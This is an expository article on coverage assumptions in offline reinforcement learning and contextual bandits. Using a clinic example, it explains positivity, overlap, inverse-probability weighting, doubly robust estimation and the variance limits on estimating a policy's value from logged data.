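# Coverage assumptions in offline decision-making: when seeing every context-action pair is enough, and when it is not

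## Learning from logged decisions: the setting

Offline decision-making is the task of choosing a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, from a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying any new actions. Computer scientists mostly study it as offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers), and statisticians who work on sequences of medical treatments study nearly the same problem as dynamic treatment regimes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual reasons for working this way. A hospital cannot assign treatments at random just to learn the best dose, a central bank cannot experiment with interest rates, and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs may want a better pricing rule without running experiments first. Hospitals do run randomised trials, but each trial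 settles few questions, and the records already exist.

How good a policy we can learn from a log depends on what the log contains. Coverage assumptions are conditions on which situations and actions appear in the log, and sometimes on how often they appear.

Our example throughout is a small clinic that treats one illness. At each visit, a clerk records what the doctor knew about the patient (age, symptoms, test results), which treatment the doctor chose, and how well the patient had recovered some weeks later. After several years, the director wants to use these records to write a treatment guideline. The information about the patient is the context x, the treatment is the action a, and the recovery score is the reward r. The behaviour policy π_b describes how the doctors chose treatments, with π_b(a | x) the probability that a patient with context x receives treatment a. The proposed guideline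 is the target policy π.

Researchers attempt this with real patients. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such work, describes the 2025 OVISS study, which used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start the drug vasopressin after the onset of septic shock. The study projected lower mortality if doctors had followed the learned timing, with an odds ratio of 0.81. This projection concerns decisions the doctors did not make, so its reliability depends on the log and the assumptions behind the projection.

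### One decision per patient

If each patient comes to the clinic only once, the problem is a contextual bandit. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) defines this as a repeated game. Each round starts with a random draw of a context together with a reward for every available action. The player sees the context, picks an action, and learns the reward of that action only. The paper's motivating example is web advertising, where the page is the context, the candidate advertisements are the actions, and the revenue from a click is the reward.

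This is a bandit problem, and a fairly simple one, because actions do not affect later contexts. Treating one patient does not change who comes in next. Rawat points out that this is a modelling choice that can be doubtful. Treating a film recommender as a contextual bandit ignores how viewers' tastes shift with what they watch. The assumption looks safe for the clinic unless the illness is infectious.

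The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the clinic used it:

V(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a | x) r̄(x, a)

Here p(x) is the share of patients with context x, and r̄(x, a) is the mean recovery of those patients if the clinic gives them treatment a. An optimal policy π* has the highest value available. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) measure any other policy π by its suboptimality, V(π*) − V(π), which is the average recovery the clinic loses by using π instead of π*.

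r̄(x, a) is hard to estimate because each round has a reward for every action, but the log records only the reward for the action taken. If a patient took treatment A, even perfect records could not show how she would have recovered on treatment B, because she never took it. In a collection of labelled photographs, by contrast, one correct label is enough to mark any classifier right or wrong on that photograph. A row of the clinic's log is direct evidence only about guidelines that would have given that patient the same treatment. To learn about B, the director has to look at other patients with a similar context who did take B. Coverage is the assumption that such patients exist. They also have to be comparable, and they may not be if something unrecorded influenced both the doctor's choice and the recovery (hidden confounding).

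### Judging a guideline and finding one

The director might already have a guideline and want to know how well it would work, which is the problem of off-policy evaluation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states the aim as an accurate and precise estimate of a target policy's value from data that a different policy collected. The paper deals with a convenient case in which the people who collect the data also design the behaviour policy, so they know every probability π_b(a | x) and randomise the actions themselves. At the clinic, nobody randomised the doctors' actions or recorded their probabilities.

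Or the director might have no guideline and want the best one the log can support, which is policy optimisation. She can evaluate "always give A" without any records of patients on B, but to find the best guideline she has to compare many candidates. Choosing the one with the highest estimate tends to favour candidates whose estimates are high by luck, most likely because they use treatments that few patients received. Optimisation is easier in one respect. If the director can tell from the records only that A beats B for elderly patients, she can choose A for them without knowing how well either treatment works.

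There can also be little evidence that a fitted rule is the right one. Rawat recounts an analysis by Laber and colleagues (2014) of 138 children with ADHD in a two-stage randomised trial. The method they used always returns a recommendation for each child, and its fitted rule was to start with medication for children who had taken it before and with behavioural treatment for the others. But every 90 per cent interval for the difference between the two starting treatments included zero.

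### When treatment changes the patient

Many patients return, and their condition when they do depends partly on what the doctor did last time. A Markov decision process models this. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes the version in which each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. A state s replaces the context. At step h, the policy picks an action a_h in state s_h, which yields a reward r_h. The next state comes from a probability distribution that depends on both s_h and a_h. The value of a policy is now the expected sum of the H rewards, and a contextual bandit is the special case H = 1.

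The state must contain everything from the past that helps predict the next state and reward, given the action. This is the Markov property, and it is a strong requirement for a clinic's records to meet. For example, if last month's dose still helps predict what happens next, the state must include it.

A trajectory is the record of one patient's whole course, from first state to last reward. In STAR*D, a large trial of depression treatments, early actions shaped the later part of the log. All 4,041 adults began on citalopram. Schulte and colleagues (2014), whose analysis Rawat retells, studied the next two levels of treatment as two decisions, each a choice between switching treatment and adding to the current one. They had complete records for 795 patients who entered level 2, and 330 of those patients went on to level 3. The depression score after the level-2 decision determined who continued,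 so that decision affected both how patients fared and which of them had level-3 data.

The occupancy d^π of a policy π is the distribution over state-action pairs that the policy produces. We write d^π_h(s, a) for the probability that a patient treated under π is in state s at step h and receives action a. In a contextual bandit, the occupancy is p(x) π(a | x), and changing the guideline changes only π(a | x), since the same patients arrive whatever the guideline. In a Markov decision process, changing the guideline also changes the distribution of states. Suppose the clinic's doctors nearly always start with the mild drug. Their log then holds very few second visits by patients who started on the strong one. A guideline that starts with the strong drug would make those second visits routine, so the director would be planning for patients the clinic has hardly ever seen. Coverage conditions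 for Markov decision processes therefore mostly compare the occupancy of some policy, or of all policies, with the distribution of state-action pairs in the log.

### What "enough data" can mean

People who ask whether a log is enough may be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ for the same log.

One question, called identification, is whether unlimited data of the same kind would determine the answer. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the standard definition for a statistical model: a parameter is identifiable if two different values of it never produce the same distribution of data. They also ask whether only parameters can be identified. For the clinic, the natural target is the value of a guideline rather than a parameter. That value is identifiable if any two accounts of the illness that fit the director's assumptions and would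 generate the same log also agree on the value. Suppose the doctors never gave B to patients over eighty. An account in which B cures these patients and one in which B harms them would then generate identical records. Another fifty years of the same practice would not distinguish the two accounts, and, as Rawat stresses, neither would a cleverer estimator.

Estimation concerns how many records the director needs in a finite log to get within a given distance of the right answer. A single patient over eighty on B every few years may be enough for identification but is far too little data for estimation. Che describes how theorists fix a set of assumptions and look for two bounds. The upper bound is a number of samples with which some algorithm succeeds on every problem that meets the assumptions. The lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on at least one such problem. When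 the two bounds are equal, nobody can improve on the algorithm without assuming more.

The remaining issue is generalisation, because real contexts hardly ever repeat. No two patients share an age, a full set of blood results and a medical history, so the director cannot just average over identical cases. She has to assume some regularity, for instance that recovery varies linearly with certain measurements. Che calls these representation assumptions and lists them separately from coverage, because most theorems about offline learning need some of each. Representation assumptions can also change what can be identified. If the director assumes that B works the same way at every age, she can use the records of younger patients to determine its effect on patients over eighty. Whether that assumption is reasonable is a medical question, which she cannot answer from the log when it contains no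 such patients.

"Coverage" can mean three different requirements. For identification, a probability must be above zero; for estimation, it must also not be too small; and for generalisation, the data must vary in every direction of some feature space.

### Latent parameters and linked records

The clerk's form leaves out some of the factors that determine a patient's recovery. A latent parameter is an unrecorded quantity that affects rewards or transitions. *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2024) gives the example of a patient's genetic makeup, which may determine how the patient responds to treatment. The symbol θ denotes a latent parameter of the rewards, and u denotes a hidden variable in general.

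In a latent bandit, θ is drawn at random once for each patient and stays the same throughout the trajectory. Given θ, the patient's rewards are independent. The model is quite general. Kausik and colleagues prove that any decision process without states is a latent bandit if reordering the actions only reorders the rewards, in distribution, and if the rewards on a stretch of actions do not depend on the actions before or after it.

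Whether θ matters to the director depends on what the guideline can do. If it assigns each patient one treatment based only on x, then only the average response over all values of θ matters, and the log can provide that average as long as the doctors were not acting on θ. The adaptive guideline "Start with A, and move to B if the response is poor" is good only if a poor response to A is a sign that B will do better for the same person. The average responses to A and B, however exact, don't show whether this is so.

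This requires linked records, so that the director knows which visits belong to the same patient. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses an example with coins to show why linking matters. Suppose we have a large number of coins, each with its own unknown probability p of landing heads, and we flip each one twice. If two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads each turn up for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of differently biased coins would produce more matching pairs. If we lose track of which flips came from the same coin, we know only that half the flips were heads. We then can't distinguish a bag of fair coins from one in which half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails.

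One flip per coin reveals the average of p across coins, and two flips per coin also reveal the average of p². The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, which is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the fair coins and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the trick coins. Tian and colleagues show that t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Adding more coins does not make up for short sequences. Any method's worst-case error in recovering the distribution stays above 1/(4t), measured by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to correct the estimate. Another of their examples is a dataset that records whether each of a million people had the flu in each of five years. The lower bound on the worst-case error is then 0.05, on a scale where p runs from 0 to 1, and it would be the same for a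 billion people.

That floor is less discouraging than it looks, because the method of Tian and colleagues reaches an error of order 1/t when there are enough coins, while the obvious approach of using each coin's own frequency of heads has an error of order 1/√t. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that ordinary maximum likelihood also achieves the 1/t rate, provided t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of individuals. They note that large populations with few observations per person are common in health care, and the clinic is one example.

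Theorists of offline learning work with both kinds of log. Che distinguishes datasets of independent transitions drawn from a fixed distribution from datasets of complete trajectories collected under a behaviour policy. A clinic that strips patient numbers from its files for privacy turns linked trajectories into unlinked single records, but the number of times each context appears with each treatment stays the same.

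Counting pairs is still the natural check. If every kind of patient has a positive probability of receiving every treatment (a condition called positivity), the director can make a table with a row for each context and a column for each treatment, fill each cell with the average recovery, and pick the best treatment in each row. As more patients are treated, every cell eventually fills and the averages become more precise, so collecting more data may seem to be enough.

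## Positive probability for every context-action pair, and what it identifies

Positivity means that π_b(a | x) > 0 for every action a and every context x that occurs among the patients. This condition, or a close variant of it, is also called overlap or full support. It sets no minimum probability, so one in a million is enough.

The condition comes from causal inference, where it is one half of a famous definition. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, consider two treatments, numbered 1 and 0. They write r₁ and r₀ for a patient's responses to the two treatments, and z for the treatment the patient receives. Treatment assignment is "strongly ignorable" given recorded variables v if

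(r₁, r₀) ⊥ z | v  and  0 < pr(z = 1 | v) < 1  for all v.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The independence condition rules out hidden confounding, so among patients with the same v, who receives treatment 1 does not depend on how they would respond. The inequality is positivity for two treatments. Rosenbaum and Rubin's technical report of December 1981, which has the same title, defines strong ignorability by independence alone, so the inequality was a late addition.

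The design of a randomised trial ensures that the experimenters know everything that went into the assignment and that every patient has some chance of each treatment. A clinic's ordinary records guarantee neither condition. The second, positivity, is easier to check because it concerns only recorded contexts and treatments. One elderly patient on treatment B proves that the probability of B for elderly patients is above zero. The absence of such patients is harder to interpret, since the doctors may avoid B for them on principle or may just not have used it yet.

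### Reweighting the log

Suppose the clinic has treated 1,000 patients and scores recovery from 0 to 100. The director wants to evaluate the guideline "A for younger patients, B for the elderly".

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Mean recovery | π_b(a \| x) | π(a \| x) | Weight π/π_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | A | 450 | 70 | 0.75 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Younger | B | 150 | 60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
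| Elderly | A | 360 | 40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Elderly | B | 40 | 55 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

In the records, 490 patients received the treatment the guideline prescribes. Their average recovery is 68.8, which overestimates the guideline's value because the elderly are 40 per cent of all patients but only 8 per cent of these 490. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each reward by π(a | x)/π_b(a | x), so each elderly patient on B counts as ten. The weighted average over all 1,000 records is (450 × 4/3 × 70 + 40 × 10 × 55)/1,000 = 64, compared with 57.1 under the doctors' actual choices.

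To see why this works, and what it takes for granted, let m(x, a) be the mean recorded reward of patients with context x who received a. With unlimited records, the average of r · π(a | x)/π_b(a | x) over the log is

Σ_x p(x) Σ_{a: π_b(a | x) > 0} π_b(a | x) · [π(a | x)/π_b(a | x)] · m(x, a).

The director needs the logging probabilities to compute the weights. She can estimate them by counting if there are few contexts, as in the table. If there are many, most appear only once, and counting then gives each treatment an estimated probability of 0 or 1. Rosenbaum and Rubin therefore recommend modeling treatment choice, for example with a logistic regression.

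The factor π_b(a | x) cancels, because the sum includes only pairs for which it is above zero:

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_{a: π_b(a | x) > 0} π(a | x) m(x, a).

Next we replace m(x, a), the recovery of the patients who received a, with r̄(x, a), the mean recovery if every patient with context x received a:

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_{a: π_b(a | x) > 0} π(a | x) r̄(x, a).

This step assumes there is no hidden confounding, which a later section discusses. Accurate logging probabilities do not guarantee this, because the director may know that exactly one elderly patient in ten received B even though the doctors picked the fittest tenth. The step also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' recovery, which Rosenbaum and Rubin note can fail when patients compete for resources. If treatment B is a course with the clinic's only physiotherapist, elderly patients may do well when forty of them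 take it but not when four hundred do.

Finally, we extend the inner sum to all actions:

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a | x) r̄(x, a) = V(π).

The extra terms are zero if, in every context, π chooses only actions that π_b sometimes chose there. Positivity is therefore necessary only for the context-action pairs that π can produce. Our guideline never gives B to younger patients, so we could find its value just as easily if the doctors had never given B to them.

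V(π) describes future patients only if their contexts follow the same distribution p(x) as those in the log. If 70 per cent of next year's patients are elderly, the guideline's value will be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 55 = 59.5 instead of 64. The director can correct for this if she knows the new mix, every context in it appears in the log, and patients with the same context respond as before.

The same premises justify a simpler method, filling in the table and averaging its cells, which also gives 64. Cerulli (2024), in *Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios*, calls this regression adjustment and compares it with inverse-probability weighting. He links the weights to an estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for stratified samples. With real data, regression adjustment can go wrong if the model of rewards has the wrong form, and weighting can go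 wrong if the model of treatment choice does. A "doubly robust" estimator uses both models and is consistent if either is right. It doesn't protect against an empty cell, because there are no rewards there to correct the reward model.

### What an unseen pair leaves open

If the doctors never give action a₀ to patients with context x₀, as in the earlier example of B for patients over eighty, the log contains no information about the rewards of a₀ for those patients. A record (x, a, r) has probability p(x) · π_b(a | x) · P(r | x, a), which is zero for the pair (x₀, a₀) whatever its rewards are. Two reward models that differ only in those rewards therefore give every possible log the same probability. But the value of any policy π that gives a₀ to these patients differs between the two models by p(x₀) π(a₀ | x₀) times the difference in mean reward.

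The argument applies to each pair separately. If nothing links the rewards of different pairs, the director can't learn anything about a missing pair from ten thousand well-covered ones. She therefore needs positivity for every pair to evaluate every possible policy. In rare cases, she can find the best policy with slightly less. For example, if elderly patients on A always scored 100, she would not need to know how they do on B.

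The rewards in our example are at least bounded, and this limits the damage. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into the part from pairs the log can contain, which unlimited data would determine, and the part from pairs it cannot. Let q(π) be the probability that π chooses an unseen pair:

q(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_{a: π_b(a | x) = 0} π(a | x).

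If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the undetermined part lies between q(π) · r_min and q(π) · r_max. This leaves an interval of width q(π) · (r_max − r_min) for the value of π, however long the log is. These bounds are a version of those Charles Manski proposed for treatment effects in 1990.

Now suppose that fifty of the director's 400 elderly patients were over eighty, and that all fifty received A, with a mean recovery of 30. The forty elderly patients who received B were therefore all eighty or younger. The pairs she has seen contribute 0.6 × 70 + 0.35 × 55 = 61.25 to the value of the guideline "B for all the elderly". Giving B to the over-eighties would add between 0 and 5, so the value is between 61.25 and 66.25.

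That is enough to prefer the guideline to current practice, whose value is 57.1, but not to choose between it and a more cautious guideline that keeps people over eighty on A. The more cautious guideline has a value of 61.25 + 0.05 × 30 = 62.75.

The earlier figure of 64 came from the same thousand records. With "elderly" as a single context, every cell had patients in it, so nothing showed that the calculation was using younger patients' mean recovery on B for the over-eighties. Whether positivity holds depends on how finely the director describes her patients. A coarse description fills the cells, but it can leave out a factor, such as great age, that affected both the doctors' choice and the recovery. Each detail she adds makes hidden confounding less likely but empty cells more likely, and no description is guaranteed to avoid both problems. I suspect most analysts encounter the positivity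 problem more often through this trade-off than through a formal policy of withholding treatments.

She can narrow the range by assuming, as Khan and colleagues do, that an action's mean reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between contexts. Suppose patients aged exactly eighty average 50 on B, and all the over-eighties are 85. If mean recovery on B changes by at most one point per year of age, the over-eighties would average between 45 and 55 on B, and the guideline's value is between 63.5 and 64. Giving B to all elderly patients then beats the cautious guideline. This holds for any L below 4 points per year. At 4, B could be as bad as A for the oldest patients. Whether recovery can fall that steeply with age is again a medical question.

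### Learning a policy when support is missing

Missing pairs do more harm when an algorithm searches many policies for the one with the highest weighted average. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that inverse-probability weighting in effect gives every unseen pair a reward of zero. The search therefore tends to avoid unseen actions when rewards run from 0 to 1, because zero is the worst possible outcome, and to favor them when rewards run from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best.

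In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unseen actions 60 per cent of the time and each earns −1, weighting leaves out their contribution of −0.6, so the bad policy scores −0.1 and ties with the good one. More data does not break the tie. They prove that, in the worst case, the loss can reach the reward range times the largest q(π) among the candidate policies.

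They also found a convenient way to measure q(π), which they call the support divergence. The average weight in the log, which can be calculated without the rewards, equals 1 − q(π) in expectation. If patients over eighty are a separate context, the forty patients on B come from a group of 350 and each have weight 8.75. The average weight is then (450 × 4/3 + 40 × 8.75)/1,000 = 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the share of patients over eighty. With the coarse description, the average is exactly 1, so the check detects a gap only if the contexts are defined finely enough to show it.

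Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Restrict the actions. The learned policy may choose only actions that the logging policy could have chosen in that context. This removes the bias, but the policy can never pick a better action that the log lacks. It also has to consult the old logging policy for each new patient.
- Extrapolate the rewards. The learner fills each empty cell with a guess, either the lowest possible reward or a regression's prediction. The remaining bias is the average error of the guesses, weighted by how often the policy relies on them.
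- Restrict the policies. The learner considers only policies with q(π) below some limit κ, using the average weight to estimate q(π). A limit of 0.05 would allow the guideline that gives B to the over-eighties, but not one that tries untested treatments on half the clinic.

They tested these methods on image classification and credit-card data converted into bandit problems, setting small logging probabilities to zero to create gaps. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best one. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation both did well on both datasets, but doubly robust estimation got worse when its regression lacked useful inputs. Policy restriction avoids this problem because it uses no regression. On the images, the accuracy of policy restriction fell only from about 88 to 85 per cent as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43 to 81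 per cent, and they recommend it for practical use. It limits how much a policy can use unseen pairs, but every unseen pair that a permitted policy does use could still be a bad choice.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) reviews more options from later work. In one, the director asks what would happen if the doctors' existing odds of choosing B went up somewhat, instead of what would happen if all the elderly received B. This never requires a treatment the doctors had ruled out. Tamano keeps the original question and uses patients' earlier contexts. If doctors never give B to someone whose blood pressure is low today, they may still have given it to people whose pressure was low last month and has since recovered. The method computes its weights from last month's context, where both treatments occur. It requires the reward model's error to be the same for all patients with the same earlier context and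 treatment, whatever their condition today.

That assumption links unseen pairs to seen ones, as Khan and colleagues' limit on L does. Two accounts can fit the same log but differ on unseen pairs, so no method can return a single correct value for a policy that uses unseen pairs unless it assumes something about them.

### States as well as actions

For patients who return, each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the records contain every pair (s, a) at every step with positive probability, and there is no hidden confounding. For each pair the director can average the rewards to get r̄_h(s, a), and count how often each next state followed to get P_h(s′ | s, a). She then works backwards from the last visit, with V_{H+1} = 0:

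V_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) [r̄_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′)].

Averaging V₁ over the patients' starting states gives the value of π. Every term on the right-hand side comes from the log or from the guideline, so the value of every policy is identifiable. If she takes the best action at each state instead of averaging over π's choices, the same calculation gives an optimal policy. She doesn't need to know which visits belong to the same patient, since the state holds whatever matters about the past.

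Rawat proves a version of this that uses the patient's whole recorded history instead of the state. The director then doesn't have to assume that her states satisfy the Markov property, but there are far more histories than states, so more cells need data.

Requiring π_b(a | s) > 0 for every state and action is weaker than requiring every state-action pair to appear in the log. Suppose every patient arrives with a mild illness, and mild cases never become severe under either treatment. The doctors choose between treatments A and B by coin toss, and would do the same for a severe case. Then π_b(a | s) is 1/2 for both treatments in both states, but the log contains no severe patients. The records would be the same whether A or B cures severe cases.

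This ignorance doesn't affect the value of any guideline for patients who arrive with the mild form, because no guideline can bring them to the severe state. Suppose a nearby hospital closes and a fifth of new arrivals are severe. If each patient makes two visits, worth up to 100 points each, the value of any guideline becomes uncertain by 0.2 × 200 = 40 points.

An unreached state causes trouble here only because the starting states changed. Suppose instead that the starting states stay the same, the log follows patients to the end, and the doctors give every action some probability in every state they see. Then the log eventually contains every state that any policy could reach, because each action and transition on the way to such a state has positive probability, so some logged patients will follow that path. This is why Rawat's theorem requires positivity only at histories that the log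 reaches. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding ideal, "uniform coverage", in which the data cover all states and actions, including states that no good policy would visit.

An action missing from the log early in treatment is a bigger problem than one missing at the end, because the log may also lack every state that follows that action. If the doctors never start anyone on the strong drug, the value of a guideline that starts 30 per cent of patients on it could be uncertain by 30 per cent of the reward range for the whole course of treatment.

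Inverse-probability weighting also extends to several visits, but the director then needs records linked across visits. She multiplies each reward by the product of the ratios π/π_b for all of that patient's treatments so far. If the doctors choose B one time in ten and the guideline always prescribes it, a patient who receives B at each of the first three visits has a weight of 1,000 by the third. The identity still holds exactly, but only about one patient in a thousand will have received B all three times.

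## Why a positive probability can still be too small

A weight of 1,000 makes the estimate correct on average over many possible logs, but the director has only one. The likely error of the estimate from that log depends on how often the doctors chose the treatments the guideline prescribes.

With one visit per patient and n independent records, the inverse-probability estimate is an average of n terms w · r, where w = π(a | x)/π_b(a | x). Its variance is

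Var = (1/n) · (E[w²r²] − V(π)²).

The squared weight has π_b² in its denominator. Averaging over the log multiplies by π_b once, which cancels one of the two factors and leaves the other:

E[w²r²] = Σ_x p(x) Σ_a [π(a | x)²/π_b(a | x)] · [r̄(x, a)² + σ²(x, a)].

Here σ²(x, a) is the variance of recovery among patients with context x who receive a. If the doctors choose a treatment half as often, its term in this sum doubles.

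Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records of patients who all share one context, and the doctors gave treatment C with probability 0.001. About ten records are then useful for evaluating the guideline "always give C", each with a weight of 1,000. If recovery on C has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the variance of the estimate is (2,900/0.001 − 2,500)/10,000, or about 290. The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Most of this error comes from chance variation in how many patients received C. If thirteen patients received it, the estimate would be 65 even if their recovery averaged exactly 50.

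The director can remove that part of the error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which here means averaging the scores of the patients on C. This lowers the standard error to about 6. To lower it to 2, she needs a hundred patients on C, which requires a log of 100,000 patients.

With several contexts, a reward model does the same job. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, use a formula for the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimator when the logging probabilities are known. If r̂ is the fitted reward model, the error is 1/n times the sum of three terms:

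- E[w²σ²], the noise in patients' recovery, magnified by the squared weights;
- the variance of the guideline's value from one context to another;
- the average, over contexts, of the variance of w · (r̂ − r̄), which is the reward model's error magnified by the weights.

Plain weighting is the special case r̂ = 0. Consider the guideline "A for younger patients, B for the elderly" and the table of 1,000 patients, with a standard deviation of 20 in every cell. The three variance terms are 1,920, 54 and 11,870, which give weighting a standard error of 3.7 points around the true value of 64. A perfect reward model would remove the third term and reduce the standard error to 1.4. But 1,600 of the remaining 1,974 comes from the elderly patients on B. If the doctors had given B to one elderly patient in a hundred instead of one in ten, the standard error would be 4.0 even with the perfect model.

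### A floor under the probabilities

Theorists usually exclude tiny probabilities by assuming strict overlap. For two treatments, this means that there is a constant η > 0 such that

η ≤ π_b(a | x) ≤ 1 − η

for both treatments and (almost) every context. With finitely many contexts, positivity always implies some floor of this kind, though it may be one in a million. With a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, every patient can have a positive probability of receiving B while no single floor holds for all of them.

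Suppose the doctors' probability of choosing B, π_b, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients. For the guideline "B for everyone", the average squared weight equals the average of 1/π_b, which is infinite because the integral of 1/p from 0 to 1 is infinite. The guideline's value is identifiable, but the weighted estimate has infinite variance at every sample size.

Errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n (the "root-n" rate), so four times as many records halve the error. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, showed that no estimator can guarantee this rate if identification depends on arbitrarily large weights. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, puts the slowest case at about n^(−1/4), where halving the error takes sixteen times as many records.

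However, the director can get the usual rate without strict overlap. Dorn measures overlap with a number γ₀ > 1 such that the share of patients whose probability of treatment is below t is at most a constant times t^(γ₀ − 1). The evenly spread probabilities above have γ₀ = 2. When γ₀ is above 2, very small probabilities are rare enough for the average of 1/π_b to be finite, and estimators with the root-n rate exist, but no such estimators exist when γ₀ is below 2. Positivity alone does not keep γ₀ from being arbitrarily close to 1, so it does not guarantee any particular rate.

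The director's confidence intervals can still be valid when convergence is slow. Dorn proves that ordinary 95 per cent intervals from a doubly robust estimator can remain valid below γ₀ = 2 if the analyst caps the largest weights, raises the cap at the right rate as the log grows, and estimates the reward model and the treatment probabilities accurately enough. The reward model corrects most of the bias the cap introduces. In simulations with very weak overlap and 10,000 records, these intervals contained the true effect 93.5 per cent of the time.

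The common alternative is to discard every patient whose probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining patients. Dorn compares the two approaches on a well-known dataset about right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients. Discarding removes 18 per cent of the patients and gives an estimated increase in mortality of 5.8 percentage points. Capping the weights and keeping everyone gives an estimate of 6.1 points, and the standard error rises only from 1.7 to 1.8. The discarded patients made little difference here, but the analyst could learn that only by including them in an estimate.

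An analyst can also report an interval that does not rely on overlap, like the bounds for unseen pairs in the previous section. However, *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) shows that when γ₀ is above 2, the best such intervals shrink more slowly than ordinary ones, at the rate n^(−2/5) for γ₀ = 3.

### Detailed records and predictable doctors

Every measurement the director adds to guard against hidden confounding also makes the doctors' choices easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how similar the treatment groups must then be for strict overlap to hold. Suppose half the patients receive each treatment and the form has k measurements, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the others within each treatment group. With a floor of η = 0.1, their bound limits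 the difference between the two groups' means to at most 2.67/√k on average across the measurements. That is 0.84 standard deviations for ten measurements, 0.27 for a hundred and 0.08 for a thousand. Doctors base their choices on the measurements, so such close balance on a thousand of them would be surprising unless nearly all were irrelevant to the choice.

Suppose each measurement follows a normal distribution in both treatment groups, with means half a standard deviation apart. Strict overlap fails even with one measurement, since almost all patients at each extreme receive the same treatment. This is harmless because such patients are very rare. The average of 1/π_b, on which the variance depends, is 2.1, compared with 2 if the doctors tossed a coin. With k independent measurements the average is (3 + e^(k/4))/2, which is 7.6 for ten measurements, 76 for twenty and about 11,000 for forty.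 It grows because the measurements together identify the treatment almost perfectly, even though no single one separates the groups well.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the treatment from the context with accuracy above 1 − η. If a program correctly predicts the clinic doctors' choices 97 per cent of the time, the floor η is at most 0.03. Discarding patients whose probabilities fall outside 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't solve the problem in that case, because it would remove at least 70 per cent of all patients.

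These results are less severe if the measurements largely repeat one another, as many blood tests do. If the doctors' choice depends on only three or four of the measurements, overlap in those few is enough. The director could also assume that the difference between A and B is the same for everyone, and estimate it from patients for whom the doctors' choice was uncertain.

### What a better estimator can save

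Wang and colleagues asked how well any estimator can do if the analyst assumes very little about rewards. They fix the distribution of contexts and both policies, and let the mean reward of each pair be anything from 0 to R_max, with variance up to σ². If contexts are continuous, so that no two patients are exactly alike, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least

(E[w²σ²] + E[w²R_max²])/(700n)

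for some rewards in this class. The theorem requires a large enough log and weights whose tails are not too heavy (slightly more than a finite variance). The constant 700 is very loose, but the rest of the expression is the right size, since both weighting and doubly robust estimation achieve it up to a constant. So in the worst case nobody can improve on weighting by more than a constant factor.

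The proof of the second term assigns each context a mean reward of either 0 or R_max at random. One patient's recovery then doesn't help predict the next patient's, however similar the two look. This problem disappears when contexts repeat. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) treats each context-action pair as a separate action and shows that averaging the rewards for each pair comes close to the best possible worst-case error as the log grows. The R_max term is then absent. We saw this difference with treatment C, where weighting had a variance of 290 and simple averaging had a variance of 40.

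Real patients are somewhere between these cases. No two are identical, but similar patients tend to respond similarly. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that doubly robust estimation easily beat plain weighting, even when its regression was too simple to be right. They also propose an estimator that uses the reward model where the weights are large and weighting elsewhere. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The estimator adds no information about patients whom the doctors almost never treated with B.

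### Long courses of treatment

The probability of any given sequence of treatments shrinks with each visit. If the doctors choose between two treatments by coin toss at each of twenty visits, a given sequence of twenty choices appears about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. The director can avoid matching whole sequences by working backwards state by state, but still needs patients who reached each state.

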